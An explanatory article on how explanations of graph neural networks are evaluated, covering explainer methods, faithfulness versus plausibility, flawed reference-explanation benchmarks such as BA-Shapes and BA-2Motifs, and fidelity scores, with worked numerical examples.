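# Measuring interpretability in graph neural networks: why explanation metrics are hard to validate

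## What does it mean to explain a graph neural network, and what would a score have to measure?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) with links between them (edges). A molecule is a graph with atoms for nodes and bonds for edges, and a payment network is a graph of accounts and transfers. Drug designers use GNNs to predict the properties of compounds, and banks can use them to look for fraud. Like most neural networks, a GNN doesn't give reasons for its predictions. Researchers have therefore written programs called explainers, which take a trained GNN and one of its predictions and mark the nodes, edges or features that mattered for that prediction.

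Explainers often disagree about the same graph, so researchers need a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Most researchers use numerical scores. It is hard to check whether these scores measure the qualities they are named after, because a trained GNN does not come with a correct explanation to compare against.

### How a GNN arrives at a prediction

Every node starts with a list of numbers, its features. For an atom these might encode the element and the charge. The GNN then updates all the nodes in rounds, called layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break a layer into three steps. A function MSG computes a message for each pair of neighbouring nodes from their current numbers. A function AGG combines the messages that arrive at a node, for instance by adding or averaging them. A function UPDATE merges the result with the node's own numbers. In one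 line:

new state of v = UPDATE( old state of v, AGG of MSG(v, u) over all neighbours u of v )

This is message passing, and training consists of adjusting the weights inside these functions.

A small example shows what it implies. Take four nodes in a row, P–Q–R–S, with one feature each: 6, 0, 12 and 30. Let each layer replace a node's number with the average of that number and its neighbours' numbers. (A real GNN also multiplies by learned weights and applies a non-linear function. The example skips both.)

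| Node | Feature | After one layer | Nodes with influence | After two layers | Nodes with influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | P, Q | 4.5 | P, Q, R |
| Q | 0 | 6 | P, Q, R | 7.7 | all four |
| R | 12 | 14 | Q, R, S | 13.7 | all four |
| S | 30 | 21 | R, S | 17.5 | Q, R, S |

After one layer, P depends only on itself and Q. After two layers, R's feature has reached P through Q, and P's final number is 5/12 of P's feature plus 5/12 of Q's plus 1/6 of R's. S has no influence on P, so raising S's feature from 30 to 3,000 still leaves P at 4.5. Ying and colleagues call the part of the graph that can reach a given node its computation graph. Their method starts from the observation that this part, with its features, contains everything the GNN can use for that node's prediction.

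The step after the last layer depends on the task. In node classification, a small ordinary network turns each node's final numbers into a label for that node (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2023, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*). In graph classification, the model first combines all the nodes into one vector by taking their mean, maximum or sum, and then assigns a single label to the whole graph. The mean of the four final numbers above is about 10.8, and S's feature supplies more than half of it. A node that cannot affect one prediction may therefore dominate another on the same graph, so an explanation only makes sense relative to a particular prediction.

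### What explainers produce

An explanation is usually either an explanation subgraph, which is the part of the input graph that the explainer marks as relevant, or a set of importance scores for the nodes, edges or features. Keeping only the parts that score above a cut-off turns the scores into a subgraph. The rest of the input graph is the explanation subgraph's complement. Most explainers are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a finished network that was not designed to explain itself.

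The methods that need the least computation use gradients. They compute how fast the prediction changes as each input changes, and treat inputs with steep slopes as important. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, object that sensitivity is not the same as importance, as the four-node example shows. P's final number is equally sensitive to P's feature and to Q's (5/12 each), yet Q's feature is 0 and contributes nothing to the 4.5. Ying and colleagues also object that a graph's edges are discrete, since each either exists or does not, and that gradients on discrete inputs can be very large but only over very small intervals.

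GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, learns a mask that multiplies each edge by a number between 0 and 1. It tunes these numbers so that the network keeps its original prediction, while a penalty keeps the mask small. It then drops edges with low values, and a second mask does the same for node features. Formally, the method looks for the subgraph that has the highest mutual information with the prediction, H(Y) − H(Y | subgraph), where H measures uncertainty. Since H(Y) is constant for a trained network, this means finding a small subgraph on which the network's output is as certain as possible. However, the training graphs may not contain fractional edges like those the mask creates. In their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) warn that such in-between values can introduce new meaning or noise into the graph.

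SubgraphX, introduced in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), searches for a subgraph directly. It starts from the whole graph and prunes nodes along the branches of a search tree, keeping only connected pieces. It scores each candidate by its Shapley value, a game-theory measure of one player's share of a joint gain. The candidate subgraph counts as one player and every nearby node as another. SubgraphX draws random groups of the other players (100 draws in the paper's experiments), compares the network's output with and without the candidate in the group, and averages the differences. Nodes outside the group stay in the graph, but their features are set to zero.

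A self-explainable GNN needs no separate explainer. Its designers jointly train one module to select a subgraph and another to predict the label from that subgraph, so the subgraph serves as the explanation. Kakkad and colleagues note that this design often reduces accuracy. Other families include methods that pass the prediction score backwards through the layers and methods that fit a simple model to the GNN's behaviour near one input, but the scoring problem is much the same for all of them.

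### Four things a score could be about

A number in a results table might measure one explanation, an explainer, a network, or a person's understanding of that network. People often confuse these, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

An explanation is good to the extent that its subgraph describes what the network used to make one prediction on one graph. The quality of an explainer depends on how reliably it produces such explanations, and an average over a test set estimates that reliability only for the networks tested. Longa and colleagues point out that several earlier comparisons used a single GNN architecture. They ran ten explainers on eight architectures and six datasets, in part to find out how much the architecture affects the explanations.

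A network's interpretability is separate from the quality of the explainer applied to it. One GNN might rely on a single compact motif (a small recurring pattern of nodes and edges, such as a ring) for every graph in a class, while another adds up hundreds of weak signals from all over the graph. No small subgraph can accurately explain the second network, so any explainer that returns small subgraphs would do badly on it, however well designed. "Interpretable" also has more than one meaning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates transparency from post-hoc explanation and describes three kinds of transparency: a person can step through the whole model in reasonable time, each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure has known properties. A model may have one of these without the others. Lipton concludes that any claim about interpretability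 should first define the term, and that papers on post-hoc methods should state an objective and show evidence that the explanations achieve it.

Most people associate interpretability with a person's understanding. *Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter by Liu, Feng and Hu, repeats a common definition of it as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. An accurate subgraph of twelve atoms may not give a chemist that understanding, and only studies with people can show whether it does.

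An experiment with SubgraphX shows how easily the levels are confused. Yuan and colleagues tested it on BA-2Motifs, a set of artificial graphs that each consist of a random base attached to either a house-shaped motif or a five-node ring. The motif determines the graph's label. For a graph that the GNN classified correctly, SubgraphX marked the house, and the researchers counted this in the explainer's favour. For a graph that the GNN misclassified, SubgraphX did not mark the ring, and the researchers took this to show that the GNN had failed to capture it. Both readings are reasonable, but a poor explainer would also have missed the ring. We cannot tell from the picture alone whether the GNN failed to capture the ring or SubgraphX failed to explain the GNN.

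### Faithfulness and plausibility

The most useful distinction for designing a score is the one Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw between faithfulness and plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Papers on explanation often mix up the two. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network used to make its prediction. Plausibility is how closely the explanation matches what people expect or have annotated. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction.

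The same gap appears with molecules. MUTAG is a collection of 188 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Chemists know that carbon rings and NO₂ groups (one nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms) tend to cause such mutations. Yuan and colleagues had no correct explanations for this dataset, so they checked whether SubgraphX marked these structures. In the two examples they show, it marked carbon rings. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but they could still be false, because the GNN might have separated the two classes by some other regularity in the 188 molecules.

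Jacovi and Goldberg argue from this distinction that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements of explanation quality, because a person who could judge would already understand the model. They say the test should not use human-provided correct answers either, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. They also treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. This matters for self-explainable GNNs, in which one module selects a subgraph and another predicts from that subgraph alone. How the two modules jointly use the subgraph remains an open question.

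They are equally wary of measuring how well people perform a task with the help of explanations. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unfaithful, bearing no relation to how the system reached its answers.

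If people cannot supply the right answer, the test has to rely on assumptions about what a faithful explanation would look like. Jacovi and Goldberg find three such assumptions behind most existing work. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be wrong about at least one of them. The second is that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Tests that delete the part an explanation marks as important and check how the prediction changes, including the fidelity scores common in GNN research, rely on this independence.

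The assumption that each part of an input contributes independently fits graphs poorly. Ying and colleagues describe an edge that matters only when another path exists to close a cycle. Deleting either the edge or the path breaks the cycle, so separate importance scores for each cannot express what the network responds to. Jacovi and Goldberg report that the field relies on the independence assumption, but they do not endorse it.

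Their last argument is that faithfulness should be measured by degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it will deviate from what the model does on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. A verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" is therefore of little use. Under a graded criterion, a method could count as faithful enough for certain tasks or certain regions of the input space. On this view, a GNN metric has to rank explanations by faithfulness, and the ranking has to be right over the range that matters in practice.

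### From a property to a metric

Nobody can observe faithfulness directly. Social scientists have long measured other unobservable quantities, such as intelligence and political ideology, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brings their methods into computer science. Such a quantity is called a construct, and a measure that infers it from observable things, using assumptions, is called an operationalization. Income, for example, can stand in for socioeconomic status, but it leaves out wealth, education and occupation. Jacobs and Wallach observe that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its operationalization as the same thing, which hides any mismatch between them. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to measure.

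*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, lists five parts of construct validity. Content validity requires that a measure cover all relevant aspects of the construct. Convergent validity requires that it correlate with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity requires that it not vary with something other than the construct. Fidelity scores can fail this requirement, since Yuan and colleagues warn that small explanation subgraphs tend to score low simply because they are small, and so they compare explainers only at similar sizes. Predictive validity requires that the measure predict other observable things that should be related to the construct, and hypothesis validity requires that it support what researchers already have reason to believe. The paper treats reliability separately, since a score can be the same on every run and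 still be systematically wrong.

Few explanation metrics have been through such checks. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics for all kinds of models, collects more than 400 of them from 362 sources and merges them into 41 groups. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys and found that papers often define the same metric name differently, and that few metrics come with any analysis of their sensitivity or stability. They propose that every new metric come with a short form listing the property it targets, the evidence that it works, its known failures, and its "gaming risk", meaning the ways a method could score well without being any better.

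That last entry matters in GNN research because many explainers optimise something close to the score later used to evaluate them. SubgraphX searches for subgraphs that strongly affect the prediction. Yuan and colleagues then evaluate it with fidelity, which is the change in the prediction when the subgraph is removed. On 50 molecules, SubgraphX scores 0.55 and GNNExplainer 0.19. Better explanations would produce such a gap, but the similarity between the search criterion and the score would also produce at least part of it, and the scores don't show how much each contributes.

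*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of interpretability into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with experts doing their actual work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simpler tasks, such as forward simulation, in which a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal quantity as a proxy for explanation quality. Nearly all GNN explanation scores belong to this last level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim consider most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the proxy.

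I think the apparent conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg, who want to keep people out of the test, is mostly about which construct to measure.

Researchers need to test a proxy for human understanding with people, but a proxy for faithfulness needs evidence about what the network used, which expert approval doesn't provide. Forward simulation falls somewhere between the two, since participants never rate the explanation and researchers compare their predictions with the model's actual output. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves mention it as a way to turn an explanation into a decision that researchers can compare with the model's.

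### Four ways to check a metric

In practice a researcher who doubts a GNN explanation metric can put it to four kinds of test.

1. Agreement with reference explanations. The researcher takes graphs for which the correct explanation is supposedly known, often called the ground truth, and sees whether explanations closer to it score better. Everything here depends on the reference being right about the network as well as about the data.
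2. Correct ranking of progressively spoiled explanations. The researcher starts from a good explanation, replaces more and more of it with irrelevant edges, and sees whether the score gets steadily worse.
3. Rejection of explanations known to be false. The researcher builds a case in which an explanation certainly does not describe how the network reached its prediction, and sees whether the metric gives it a bad score.
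4. Prediction of human understanding. The researcher measures how well people can anticipate or correct the network with the help of various explanations, and sees whether the better-scoring ones help more.

The spoiling test is perhaps the least demanding, and a metric that fails it has a serious problem. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which does not deal with graphs, puts a similar check before any comparison of methods, because "a metric that survives having its input destroyed cannot rank anything". It later compares how well its own metric and established ones detect a degraded explanation. Passing shows only that a metric responds to damage. The metric could still give full marks to an explanation that was false from the start, which is why the test with known falsehoods is also useful. Human understanding is a separate target, and success there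 would not establish faithfulness, as the example with the punctuation marks shows.

### Why graphs are harder than images

Researchers who work on images face many of the same problems in a milder form. To test whether a classifier needs some patch of a photograph, they can paint the patch grey. The choice of filler affects the result, as Gipiškis and Kurasova note for a popular deletion score. But the other pixels stay in place, and the network carries out the same operations. In a graph neural network, the edges determine which operations take place, so removing an edge changes them.

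In the row P–Q–R–S, for example, P's final number after two layers is 4.5. Suppose a researcher wants to remove R's influence on it. Deleting the edge between Q and R lowers the number to 3, but it also changes the weights, because Q now averages two numbers instead of three. P's own feature then has a weight of 1/2 in the result instead of 5/12. Setting R's feature to zero leaves the weights alone and gives 2.5. Setting it to the graph's average feature changes nothing, because that average is 12, the same as R's feature. So three reasonable ways of removing one node produce drops of 1.5, 2 and 0. If the classification threshold were 2.75, zeroing would flip P's label and deletion would not.

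No way of removing part of a graph is neutral. Yuan and colleagues set features to zero in SubgraphX because, they say, graphs are very sensitive to structural changes. But in BA-2Motifs every node has a feature vector of all 1s, so the network never sees a vector of zeros in training, and its response to one may have little to do with the node's importance. In molecules, zero might encode no element at all, and deleting a bond can leave something that is not a possible compound. Liu and colleagues describe keeping the input valid after the change as a key challenge for perturbation methods in general.

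Explanations of graphs are also harder to check by eye than explanations of images. Almost anyone can see whether a highlighted region of a photograph covers the dog. The survey by Yuan and colleagues points out that nodes may have no labels and mean nothing individually, that reading a molecule or a citation network takes specialist knowledge, and that in chemistry and biology even the specialists often don't know the answer. The SubgraphX paper also cautions that human evaluation of its pictures may be inaccurate because there is no ground truth. Both that paper and the one by Ying and colleagues therefore also report experiments on artificial graphs, where the experimenter plants the motif that determines the label and can compare the explanation with it.

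## Can an explanation be checked against a known correct answer?

The most direct way to test an explainer is to compare its output with a reference explanation. The reference may come from rules that an experimenter built into artificial data, from chemistry, or from people who marked what they considered relevant. It describes what determines the label, whereas an explanation should describe what one trained network used, and a network can get every label right by using other information. *Zorro* (2021), a paper on an explainer of that name, calls this a dilemma without a clear solution, since a trained model cannot report why it made a prediction.

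### Where reference explanations come from

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on motifs planted in random graphs. Their BA-Shapes dataset starts with a Barabási–Albert graph, which is grown by adding nodes that tend to attach to nodes with many links. Copies of a five-node house, a square with a triangular roof, are then attached to this base. Each node is labelled by its role, as the roof, shoulder or floor of a house or as part of the base. The reference explanation for a house node is the house that contains it. BA-2Motifs, the set of house and ring graphs, applies the same idea to whole graphs. According to Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, the papers that introduced PGExplainer, PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX all reused these datasets or close variants, so any flaw in the design affects much of the early literature.

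The molecules in MUTAG have no planted explanation, so researchers who want a reference use the groups that chemists associate with mutations, such as NO₂. This assumes that the group accounts for the molecule's label and that the network learned to use it. Researchers also use such references to validate other scores. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) treats BA-Shapes, another artificial dataset and a chemical dataset called Mutag0 as having known answers. On these datasets, it finds a positive rank correlation between accuracy against the references and a new score that needs no reference, and it uses this result to justify trusting the new score elsewhere. If the references misdescribe what the networks use, the new score has been validated against wrong answers.

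When a program labels molecules by a chemical rule, there is no doubt about what determines the label. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) used rules such as whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, or both a fluoride and a carbonyl group. The atoms that satisfy the rule form the reference explanation. The molecules come from a database of drug-like compounds, so the graphs are realistic even though the labels are artificial. For a rule that requires groups P and Q, the dataset has 1,200 molecules for each of the four combinations: both groups, only P, only Q, and neither. A network that detects only P can classify only three of the four combinations correctly, which limits its accuracy to 75%.

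The last source of correct answers is human annotation. For example, people can mark the words that justify the label in a graph built from a text. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, cautions that it is not always clear whether the model used what people marked in its decision. Annotation is also harder for many graphs because they are abstract, and people have no strong intuitions about which nodes should matter.

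### Turning the comparison into a number

When an explainer gives every edge an importance score, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge, with ties counting half. Suppose the three reference edges score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four other edges score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The reference edge scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5.

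When an explainer returns a subgraph, the Jaccard overlap is more natural. It divides the number of edges that the explanation and the reference share by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them:

Jaccard = |explanation ∩ reference| / |explanation ∪ reference|

In a graph with 26 edges, six might form a house. If an explainer marks eight edges and four of them belong to the house, the two sets share four edges and cover ten between them, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.4. The share of edges classified correctly would be 20 out of 26, or 77%, because the 16 edges outside both sets also count as correct.

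AUC can also overstate an explainer's accuracy when the reference is a small part of a large graph. Suppose six of a graph's 606 edges belong to the reference, and the explainer ranks twelve irrelevant edges first, then the six correct ones, then the remaining 588. Each correct edge outranks 588 of the 600 irrelevant ones, so the AUC is 0.98, even though the first twelve edges a reader would look at are all wrong. Average precision is calculated by finding the share of correct edges among those ranked so far each time a correct edge appears, then averaging those shares. In this example it is only 0.22.

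*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) identifies common pitfalls in three areas: artificial data generation, evaluation metrics, and the presentation of the final explanation. Presentation matters partly because measuring Jaccard overlap requires a cut-off for which edges to keep. A researcher who keeps exactly as many edges as the reference explanation contains is using the known answer to set the cut-off, which is impossible on data without a known answer. Dropping the low-scoring edges may also leave a subgraph that the network would label differently from the full graph.

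Sometimes several reference explanations are equally valid. If a molecule contains two benzene rings and the question is whether it contains any, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues accept the first ring, the second, or both, and report the best match. Otherwise, an explainer would score lower for highlighting only the ring that the network relied on.

### A network that looks for only one motif

AUC and Jaccard overlap compare an explanation with a reference, and neither formula includes the trained network. An explanation would therefore get the same score if it came from a program that never used the network.

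Suppose a network trained on BA-2Motifs has learned to score each graph by starting at −2 and adding 4 if the graph contains a house. It labels the graph "house" if the score is positive and "ring" if it is negative. The network labels every graph correctly, but it has no detector for rings. A ring graph scores −2, and it would still score −2 if someone replaced the ring with a chain of five nodes.

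Suppose two explainers are tested on equal numbers of house and ring graphs. Both mark the house in every house graph and score a Jaccard overlap of 1 there. On ring graphs, one explainer marks the ring and scores 1 again. The other marks nothing, because no part of the graph pushed the network towards "ring", and scores 0. The explainer that wrongly credits the ring averages 1.0, and the faithful one averages 0.5. Arguably, a faithful explanation should mark the whole graph, because the network's prediction depends on there being no house anywhere in it. That explanation would still score only 0.2 on a ring graph with 25 edges, five of them in the ring.

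### The pitfalls of Faber and colleagues

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) list this problem as one of five pitfalls in the benchmarks of the time. They call it the bias term, after the constant that a network adds regardless of its input (the −2 in the example). As Chaszczewicz recounts their argument, a network may output one class by default and detect only evidence of the other, so no explainer can find the default class's motif in what the network used.

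Redundant evidence makes overlap scores misleading even when the network uses the right motif, because it may need only part of that motif. If four of the six edges of a house are enough for the network to recognise it, an explanation with exactly those four edges has a Jaccard overlap of 0.67. An explanation with all six edges scores 1.0, even though it includes two that the network did not use.

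A trivial explanation matches the reference without using any information about the network. In BA-Shapes, the house surrounds the target node, so marking that node's nearest neighbours already does fairly well. Another trivial method is personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk visits them when it keeps restarting at the target node. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a later benchmark study, found that simple baselines like these almost always beat more sophisticated explainers on the early artificial datasets. A high score on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the network.

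The network may also be weak, as in the SubgraphX example with the misclassified ring graph. If it never learned a motif, an explainer that fails to mark that motif may be right.

Finally, the network's architecture may not fit the reference. The design can force a network to process parts of the graph outside the motif, so that no explainer could isolate the motif alone. It can also prevent the network from using part of the motif. For example, a two-layer network that averages incoming messages cannot use the edge between the two floor nodes of a house when it labels the roof node, although the reference includes that edge. Information about the edge reaches the floor nodes after one layer, the shoulders after two and the roof only after three. A faithful explanation could therefore achieve a Jaccard overlap of at most 5/6 with the reference.

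Trivial recipes raise the scores of explanations unrelated to the network, while the other four problems lower the scores of faithful explanations. High and low scores are therefore equally hard to interpret. Averaging over more graphs does not help, because the error is systematic.

### Three replacement benchmarks

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, by Faber and colleagues, still recommends checking explanations against known correct answers, but on artificial data designed to avoid the five pitfalls. Faber and colleagues distrusted the main alternative, which is to alter real graphs and see how the prediction changes. The paper's code contains three experiments, named infection, community and saturation.

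PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library for GNNs, includes a dataset with known correct explanations, *torch_geometric.datasets.InfectionDataset*. The program marks some nodes of a random graph as infected, and the network has to predict each node's distance to the nearest infected one. In a chain I–A–B where only I is infected, B's label is 2, and the reference explanation consists of the edges I–A and A–B. A network cannot get this label from B's immediate surroundings, and an explanation method that marks only B's nearest neighbours would miss the edge I–A.

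The path is a better reference than the house, but it can still be ambiguous or incomplete. If B has a second path of the same length to another infected node, either path is enough and the redundancy returns, so the experimenter has to exclude such cases or accept several answers. The path also omits part of the reason for B's label, which is 2 rather than 1 because none of B's neighbours is infected. A network that checks all the neighbours uses edges outside the path, and an explainer that reports those edges gets a lower score.

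The community experiment is named after groups of nodes that link mostly to one another. The saturation experiment runs on a one-layer network, and a comment in the code describes it as the negative-evidence experiment. Negative evidence is input that counts against a class. Saturation means a network's output has reached a level where more evidence hardly changes it. Both cause problems for explainers that measure the effect of small changes. If any one of three nodes is enough to push the output to its maximum, removing one has no effect, so all three look unimportant.

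Faber and colleagues tested saliency (plain gradients), occlusion, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. Chaszczewicz reports that PGM-Explainer did badly, that GNNExplainer had mixed results, and that no method mastered all three benchmarks. An explainer's success on planted houses was therefore a poor predictor of its success on a task with a different kind of evidence.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

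The pitfalls would matter less if networks usually learned the rule the experimenter had in mind. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, showed that you can't tell from a network's accuracy whether it has. They trained three kinds of GNN on four artificial datasets, and the best network of each kind labelled every graph correctly. But in three of the four datasets, a second rule based only on the average number of links per node also labels every graph correctly.

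In BA-2Motifs, the house motif has six edges and the five-node ring has five, so a house graph has exactly one more edge than a ring graph. Fontanesi and colleagues report an average degree of 2 for every ring graph and 2.08 for every house graph, as expected for 25-node graphs with 25 and 26 edges. Any threshold between those values separates the classes without using the motif's shape. A GNN can easily compute average degree because every node in the dataset has the same features. A layer that adds up the messages from a node's neighbours effectively counts those neighbours, and averaging the counts over the graph gives the average degree.

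In the dataset with a grid motif, average degree is at most 1.93 in one class and at least 2.20 in the other. In the dataset that combines grids and houses, the gap between the classes is from 2.30 to 2.34. Only the fourth dataset, in which the colour of the houses determines the label, has the same range of average degrees in both classes.

Fontanesi and colleagues then tried to find out which rule each network had learned. They wrote a second reference for the degree rule, marking nodes with more than three links, and computed the AUC of the same explanations against both references. For BA-2Motifs, they report results for two explainers, integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM). Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. CAM splits the network's final score into contributions from each node.

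| Network | Explainer | AUC against the planted motif | AUC against high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph echo state network | Integrated gradients | 0.776 | 1.0 |
| Graph echo state network | CAM | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| Graph isomorphism network | Integrated gradients | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| Graph isomorphism network | CAM | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| Graph convolution network | Integrated gradients | 0.893 | 0.958 |
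| Graph convolution network | CAM | 0.843 | 0.965 |

Explanations of the echo state network, whose message-passing weights stay untrained, appear mediocre when scored against the planted motif but are perfect when scored against the degree rule. A researcher who used only the motif as a reference would have blamed the explainers for what was probably a difference in the network.

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the other two networks used the motifs, but their numbers support this less well. On BA-2Motifs, the graph convolution network's explanations fit the degree rule better under both explainers. On the grid dataset, the explainers give conflicting results for the isomorphism network. When the degree reference replaces the motif, the score for integrated gradients rises from 0.863 to 1.0, while the score for CAM falls from 0.954 to 0.822. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute the pattern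 to how integrated gradients treats uninformative node features. They may be right, but the study uses explainers to find out what the networks learned, and the reliability of explainers is itself in question.

An intervention would be stronger evidence. A researcher could take a ring graph and add one edge between two nodes of the base. The graph would then have the average degree of a house graph but no house, so the degree rule and the motif rule would predict different labels. The altered graph would also differ from everything in the training data, which creates other problems. Counting edges is enough to show that the degree rule exists, even without this test.

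### When a network learns something other than its labels

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues had already produced this kind of drift deliberately. They labelled molecules by the presence of group P, but increased how often a second group, Q, appeared with P in the training data. Half of the training molecules contained neither group. As the overlap grew, the networks got worse at recognising molecules with P alone and better at recognising molecules with both. Explanations increasingly matched a reference made of P and Q together, and CAM and integrated gradients tracked the change most consistently. Scoring these explanations against P alone would have penalised them for correctly reflecting what the network had learned.

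Even the revised reference involves an assumption. The test sets contained molecules with P alone, with both groups and with neither, but none with Q alone. A network that relied entirely on Q would also fail on the molecules with P alone and succeed on those with both. Testing molecules with Q alone would have distinguished the two possibilities.

An incidental result in the same paper also suggests that the rule a network uses can differ from the reference explanation. Explanation accuracy declined late in training without overfitting, and the timing was unrelated to the network's performance on new data. The explainers may have become worse at identifying what the network used, or the network may have gradually moved to a different rule that produced the same labels. AUC against a fixed reference cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

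### When a reference can be defended

Comparison with a reference can still test an explainer if the task leaves only one solution that the network could have learned and separate evidence shows that the network learned it. The balanced chemical datasets come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Detecting only one of two required groups gives 75% accuracy, and the networks that Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues kept for comparison all performed above 95%. Those networks must have responded to both groups, or to something that reliably accompanies each. High accuracy is informative there because the designers had removed the obvious shortcuts, whereas 100% accuracy on BA-2Motifs is consistent with either of two quite different rules.

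Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues rely on accuracy more heavily in another task, where the network predicts a measure of solubility computed by a formula that gives each type of atom a weight. They concede that the networks might have found some other way to predict it, but take the networks' accuracy as a sign that they had not. This inference is weaker without balancing, and the later results on average degree are evidence against it.

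*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) tried to build the safeguards into the data. Its generator, ShapeGGen, produces artificial graphs with reference explanations and lets researchers vary properties such as graph size, the distribution of links, and whether linked nodes tend to be alike. The designers accept Faber and colleagues' criticism that a reference is invalid for a network that doesn't rely on it, and claim that ShapeGGen's references avoid the known pitfalls.

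A generator can remove redundant motifs and make trivial recipes fail, but it has less control over training. A network may be weak, rely on a default class or have too few layers to cover the whole motif, so each new network needs its own check. This affects how to read one of the main findings in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, that the leading explainers fail when the reference is large. The explainers may well be bad at finding large structures, but a larger motif also gives the network more opportunity to recognise it from a part, in which case a correct explanation would be smaller than the reference.

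The ranking of explainers did not carry over to other data either. Chaszczewicz notes that SubgraphX did best on the generated graphs, while gradient methods did best on three real datasets that the researchers had modified so that each graph had a unique explanation. The graphs, networks and reference explanations all changed, so the reversal has no single obvious cause.

Chemical benchmarks from 2025 use real molecules, with a wider range of tasks and known reasons for each label. This addresses the complaint that random graphs with houses don't resemble anything chemists study. Other researchers have recently built simple GNNs by hand, so that explanations can be checked against the network's known logic.

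Knowing the labelling rule of a chemical benchmark is not enough to defend its reference explanations, because a network may not follow that rule. Chemical groups occur together in real compounds, and if most molecules with group P also contain group Q, a network may use either to predict the label. Balancing one pair of groups does not balance every other property of the molecules. Molecules that lack the group in question have no atoms for a reference to mark. The AUC is then undefined, since there are no pairs of marked and unmarked atoms to compare, and the Jaccard overlap is zero for any explanation that marks an atom. A benchmark has to score such molecules by a separate criterion or leave them out, in which case it tests explanations for only one of the two classes.

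The correct explanation is fully known for a hand-built network, but such networks are unlike the ones people want explained. For a trained network, a researcher has to alter parts of the graph and measure which changes affect the prediction. The more thorough this testing is, the closer it comes to explaining the network without an explainer. Such testing is feasible for a planted house motif or a benzene ring, but much harder for MUTAG, because nobody has a complete list of the regularities that separate its two classes.

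## What does deleting part of a graph reveal about an explanation?

Researchers who have no reference explanation usually test by deletion. They remove the explanation subgraph from the input, run the trained network on the rest, and measure how much the prediction changes. The test works on any dataset and, unlike AUC and Jaccard overlap, involves the network itself. Its weakness is that the network has to make a prediction about a damaged graph that may be unlike anything in the training data.

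### Fid+, Fid− and sparsity

The usual deletion scores are fidelity plus (Fid+) and fidelity minus (Fid−), which Yuan and colleagues define in their survey. Let f(G) be the probability that the network gives to its original prediction when it receives the whole graph G, and let S be the explanation subgraph. Then:

Fid+ = average over graphs of [ f(G) − f(G without S) ]

Fid− = average over graphs of [ f(G) − f(S alone) ]

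A high Fid+ suggests that S is necessary, because the predicted probability drops when S is deleted. A Fid− near zero suggests that S is sufficient, because the probability barely changes when everything else is deleted. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a molecule contains two toxic groups, and either one is enough for the network to predict "toxic". Deleting either group might lower the probability of "toxic" from 0.90 to 0.89, while either group alone might give 0.88. Each group is then sufficient (Fid− is 0.02), but neither is necessary (Fid+ is 0.01).

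The accuracy versions of both scores replace each probability with 1 if the network predicts the target label and 0 if it does not. If the target is the network's own original prediction, Fid+ becomes the share of graphs whose label changes when S is removed, and Fid− becomes the share whose label changes when only S is kept. If the target label's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.55, the graph adds 0.35 to the probability version but nothing to the accuracy version, because the predicted label stays the same. Yuan and colleagues note that the probability version is more sensitive. *GraphFramEx* recommends the accuracy version for classification and uses it for its own results.

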